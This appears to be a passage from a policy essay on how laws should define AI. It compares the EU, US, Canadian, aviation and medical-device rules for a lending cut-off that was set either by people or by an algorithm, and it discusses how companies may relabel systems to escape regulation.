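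Canada's directive doesn't bind private lenders. If a federal loan programme ran the same code, the directive would apply however the programme had chosen the number, unless legislation had set it. The Government of Canada's scope guide includes criteria developed by human judgement, by a system on its own, or by a combination of the two.

### The same number in an aircraft and a glucose alarm

Suppose two companies make software that warns pilots when engine oil is hotter than 140 °C. Engineers at one company chose that threshold from experience, and an algorithm at the other found it in records of past engine failures. Either company can write the requirement "warn above 140 °C", trace the code to it, and test the program at 139, 140 and 141 °C. DO-178C works equally well for both because the threshold, unlike a weight in a neural network, has a clear purpose.

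It is less clear whether the fitted number would also need learning assurance. A regulator could treat it as a very small model under the draft aviation standard. The draft goes no higher than level C, so a company could then use 140 in a level A function if engineers had set it, but would have no agreed way to get approval for the same number if an algorithm had fitted it.

If software alerts a clinician when a continuous glucose monitor reads below 70 milligrams per decilitre, the FDA would regulate it as a medical device whether its maker took that threshold from a clinical guideline or fitted it to patients' records. Some of the agency's recommendations for AI, such as keeping training and test data separate, would make sense for the fitted threshold, but it isn't obvious that the FDA would consider a single fitted threshold to be AI.

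| Rules | People chose the number | An algorithm chose the same number |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | probably outside | uncertain |
| US bank guidance | outside if no theory underpins the rule, otherwise uncertain | uncertain, perhaps outside |
| Canada's directive, for a federal programme | covered | covered |
| Aviation | DO-178C | DO-178C; learning assurance uncertain |
| US medical device law | device law | device law; AI guidance uncertain |

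### What the origin of a number changes

Alder and Birch refuse the same people, so the origin of the 40 per cent can't make one program more harmful than the other. Any test of the finished code will also give the same result at both banks. But someone who wants to know whether 40 per cent is a good number has to ask the two banks different questions.

At Birch, a reviewer would ask who the 1,000 borrowers were. If the bank used to refuse everyone with debts above 50 per cent of income, its records can't show whether such people would have repaid. The reviewer would also want the cut-off tested on other borrowers, because the algorithm chose the one that looked best on these 1,000 and some of its apparent success is probably luck. At Alder, the reviewer would ask for the committee's reasons and any evidence behind them. A single legal duty to justify the cut-off and compare it with later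 defaults could cover both banks, even though they would hand over different documents.

An inspector who opens the two programs sees "40" in both. A law that applies only to Birch therefore has to rely on the minutes and the development records to establish whom it covers, and the banks hold those documents.

Poretschkin shows that this can happen with realistic software too, by building two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For one, decision trees chose the bands and an automatic procedure chose the characteristics. For the other, people made both choices, using statistics as a guide. Logistic regression then set the points for both. These are the points for the number of times a borrower had recently been 30 to 59 days late:

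| Late payments | Mostly automatic scorecard | Hand-designed scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 8 |
| one | −13 | −14 |
| two or more | −28 | −29 |

The two scorecards have identical bands and almost identical points, and they rank borrowers about equally well, with AUCs of 0.852 and 0.850. Yet Poretschkin puts the mostly automatic one at level 3 and the hand-designed one at level 1, so only the first is clearly an AI system.

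The scorecards differ more for monthly income, where the trees made eight bands with edges such as 3,332.50 and the people made five with edges such as 3,000 and 5,000. In Poretschkin's view, an analyst who merges two of the algorithm's bands doesn't change the scorecard's level, but one who replaces all the algorithm's edges does. An analyst who rounds 3,332.50 to 3,300 is somewhere in between. The legal status of a scorecard could then depend on how heavily someone edited it, which the finished table doesn't show. A regulator who looked only at the final regression would put both scorecards at level 1. Poretschkin therefore argues for examining the whole development process.

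### Learned parts inside written limits

Many systems combine written rules with learned models. Suppose an ensemble of decision trees sets each customer's credit limit, and a written rule caps it at $10,000. Engineers can verify the cap without understanding the trees, and it limits what the bank can lose on any one customer. But the cap doesn't help a reliable customer whose limit the trees set at only $500. Written limits can replace evidence about the learned part, but only for harms that someone can write a limit to prevent.

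A written rule can also depend on the output of a learned model. A model might read applicants' bank statements and label each income "stable" or "unstable", and a line of ordinary code might then refuse everyone labelled "unstable". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "reverse AI washing" for adding a layer of ordinary software to an AI system so that it seems to fall outside the AI Act. It also describes designs in which AI prepares data in advance for conventional software to look up. A bank could run its tree ensemble on every combination of five characteristics with ten bands each and store the 100,000 answers in a table, so that the program handling applications contains no model.

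The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would block some of these designs. Regulators would assess a split system as a whole, including one made of AI agents that act in linked steps. A module that would be exempt on its own would lose its exemption if the combined system influenced key aspects of a high-risk decision. Only parts that are genuinely separable and don't materially influence individual decisions could stay exempt.

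However, the draft is about which AI systems are high-risk, and the owner of the lookup table would say the table isn't an AI system. The best answer comes from the Commission's earlier guidelines on the definition of an AI system, which emphasise how a system was built. A learned model produced every entry in the table, so the table is a learned system. This is an advantage of drawing the line by origin, because a regulator who looked only at the finished program would see a harmless table. But the regulator still has to find out where the entries came from.

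Mixed systems are also a problem for bank guidance because, as CRA points out, the agentic systems it leaves out often contain traditional models.

### Code written by a language model

Suppose a bank employee asks a language model to write the lending program. If the employee specifies the 40 per cent figure and the model only turns the rule into code, a person still defined the rule. Engineers can read the code, trace it to the requirement and test it as they would any other code.

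The program is harder to classify if the employee asks for "a sensible lending rule" and the model picks 40. Nobody fitted that number to records of past loans, so the program isn't learned in the way Birch's is. But people didn't write its logic either, so on a literal reading, the AI Act's exclusion for rules defined solely by people doesn't apply. Yet the finished program only compares two numbers, and it is a stretch to say it infers anything.

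The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system include generative models but don't discuss ordinary code that such models write. A bank could argue that a number in such code became the bank's own when an employee approved it. That would be reasonable if the employee had checked the number against past loans, but much less so if the employee had only clicked "accept".

The US bank guidance is no clearer. The finished program isn't generative AI, so its status depends on whether it is based on a theory, and it would be hard to say what theory supports a number that a language model suggested. Canada's directive avoids the question by covering criteria from either source.

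### A language model told to follow a written policy

Instead of writing code, a bank could also instruct a language model in plain English to refuse applicants whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income, unless their income has fallen only temporarily. This is a learned system because the logic that leads from an application to an answer is in the model's weights, though the bank might call it rule-based because people wrote the policy. It is at the top of Poretschkin's scale, and the AI Act clearly covers it.

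The written policy does make the system easier to test. For the first half of the instruction, a tester can calculate the right answers to 10,000 invented applications and compare them with the model's. If the model is wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases, it makes 50 errors, where a correct line of code would make none. The second half can't be tested this way, because people disagree about which falls in income are temporary.

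The bank could move the 40 per cent test into ordinary code and use the model only to read documents and judge whether a fall is temporary. This would prevent arithmetic errors, but the model could still misread a payslip and cause a wrongful refusal. The system would again mix written and learned parts.

US model guidance excludes this system because it is generative AI, but the OCC's November framework for examiners covers it. The Government of Canada's directive distinguishes chatbots by what they do. It covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officials, but not one that only directs people to government websites.

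Adding a human reviewer wouldn't take the system out of the EU's high-risk category because, according to the European Commission's 2026 draft, a reviewer doesn't change a system's purpose. The reviewer's role may still help show that the system does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, which can qualify it for an exemption.

### What a legal definition has to do

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, sets out six requirements for a legal definition, drawn from EU and US legal principles and good legislative practice:

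- It doesn't cover cases that need no regulation, which would be disproportionate.
- It doesn't miss cases that need regulation, which would make the law ineffective.
- It is precise enough to show clearly whether a case is covered.
- People without expert knowledge can understand it, at least in principle.
- Officials can apply it with little effort, using information they typically have.
- It still works when technology changes.

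Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI are too vague and far too broad, covering programs that play games, for example. Some also miss dangerous systems. Schuett therefore advises lawmakers not to use the term "AI" to set the scope of a law, but to start from the risks they want to reduce and define the techniques, applications or capabilities that cause them.

Schuett argues that definitions based on a technique are precise and practicable because it is easy to find out which technique a system uses. Alder and Birch are a counterexample, because their code doesn't show the technique, and even with full records, people could disagree about whether trying 99 cut-offs counts as machine learning.

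Schuett also suggests that a recruiting system based on simple statistics would pose less risk than one based on supervised learning. But logistic regression is both a simple statistical method and a form of supervised learning. Epic's older sepsis model used logistic regression and did worse than the more complex model that replaced it.

### Five lines compared

Regulators could divide software by whether it learned its logic, whether it infers, whether it adapts after deployment, how opaque it is, or how bad a failure would be. Schuett calls the paper's ratings subjective, and applying the six requirements to these ways of dividing software also takes judgement.

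| Line | Harmless software it covers | Harmful software it misses | Where it is unclear | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | film recommendations | Robodebt, MCAS | edited scorecards, code from a language model | records of how people built the system |
| Inference | film recommendations, a small expert system for choosing wine | probably Robodebt | regression, expert systems | the same records and a legal interpretation |
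| Adaptation | a phone keyboard that learns its owner's spelling | Robodebt, any frozen model | how large a change counts | update logs |
| Opacity | a neural network that sharpens holiday photos | readable rules that are wrong | who must be able to understand the system | the system and people to explain it |
| Consequence | little, if the threshold is sensible | harms that nobody foresaw | which effects are "significant" | knowledge of how people use the system |

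Whether a system learns from data is a sensible test for applying duties about training data, but a law that covered only learned systems would leave out the people harmed by Robodebt, which was rule-based.

A line based on inference has the same gap and is harder to apply. The European Commission warns against applying its definition "mechanically" and says that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible. This flexibility helps the definition stay usable as technology changes, but leaves companies less sure whether it covers their systems.

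Adaptation is fairly easy to observe, but a law limited to adaptive systems would miss nearly all the software in this debate. It would also have to define which changes count. The Government of Canada has a similar problem with systems older than its directive. The directive applies to them if a department significantly modifies them, but retraining doesn't count if it has no significant effect on how the system works.

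Opacity comes closest to the engineers' reason for demanding special evidence. It would separate the 16-line scorecard from the 10,000 trees, although both are learned, and it could cover the French tax program. But a system that is clear to its programmer can baffle a loan officer. Opacity therefore works better as a matter of degree, as the Government of Canada treats it in its impact questionnaire.

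Consequence is the best of the five lines for deciding which software to regulate. It covers Robodebt, excludes holiday photo software and doesn't depend on current technology. Its main weakness is that it doesn't determine what evidence regulators should require, because a neural network and a hand-written rule that could do equal harm need different tests.

Schuett recommends combining several elements in one definition. One example in the paper is a law covering facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and based on supervised learning. Combining elements reduces needless regulation, but every added condition gives companies another way to avoid regulation. A police force could escape that law by using facial recognition built with another method.

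A safer law would use consequence to determine which programs it covers, and the other properties to determine what extra evidence it requires. Alder and Birch would then both have to justify the 40 per cent cut-off, log their refusals and explain them. Birch would also have to describe its 1,000 borrowers and test the cut-off on others. If Birch falsely claimed that a committee had chosen the cut-off, it would avoid only the questions about its data.

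### How companies might respond

Complying with any of these rules costs money, so companies have a reason to stay on the cheaper side of the line. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17 per cent.

A line based on learning could push some companies towards simpler methods. Poretschkin's results suggest that a lender might get a scorecard that is easier to explain and lose little accuracy, since the hand-designed scorecard was nearly as accurate as the mostly automatic one. However, that comparison used one dataset, smaller than those lenders typically use, and both scorecards still relied on regression. A hospital could end up with a much less accurate warning system, as the gap between NEWS and eCART in the Yale study suggests.

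Other companies might keep the same technology and describe it differently. Yew and colleagues find precedents in other industries. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that didn't legally count as genetically modified. Chrysler designed a small vehicle for 2001 to count as a light truck under US environmental rules, which were less demanding for light trucks than for passenger cars. These cases make relabelling plausible, but neither involves software. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoidance of the AI Act had been documented when they wrote in 2025.

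Evidence from banking is also thin. *Implications of the Updated Interagency MRM Guidance* (2026), by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, predicts that smaller banks may remove some low-risk models from their inventories and validate them less often or not at all, but it doesn't count banks that have done so. Removing these models might not be avoidance either, because the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the agencies narrowed their definition to cover fewer systems.

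Companies can also game a line based on consequence. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could present an AI product for schools as a general-purpose model that is also useful in education, to avoid the high-risk rules. But a company can also avoid such rules honestly by using its program for something less important, which reduces the possible harm. If the law covered only learned systems, a company could avoid it by replacing a 40 per cent figure fitted to data with the same figure chosen by a committee, which would change nothing for applicants.

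The AI Act's duties for credit scoring are due to begin in December 2027, and researchers may then be able to measure some of their effects. Under the European Commission's draft, systems that assess individuals are high-risk, while those that assess only companies aren't. If banks started replacing learned models with hand-written rules for consumer loans but not for company loans, the Act would be a likely cause. Researchers could then check whether the new rules refused more people who would have repaid.
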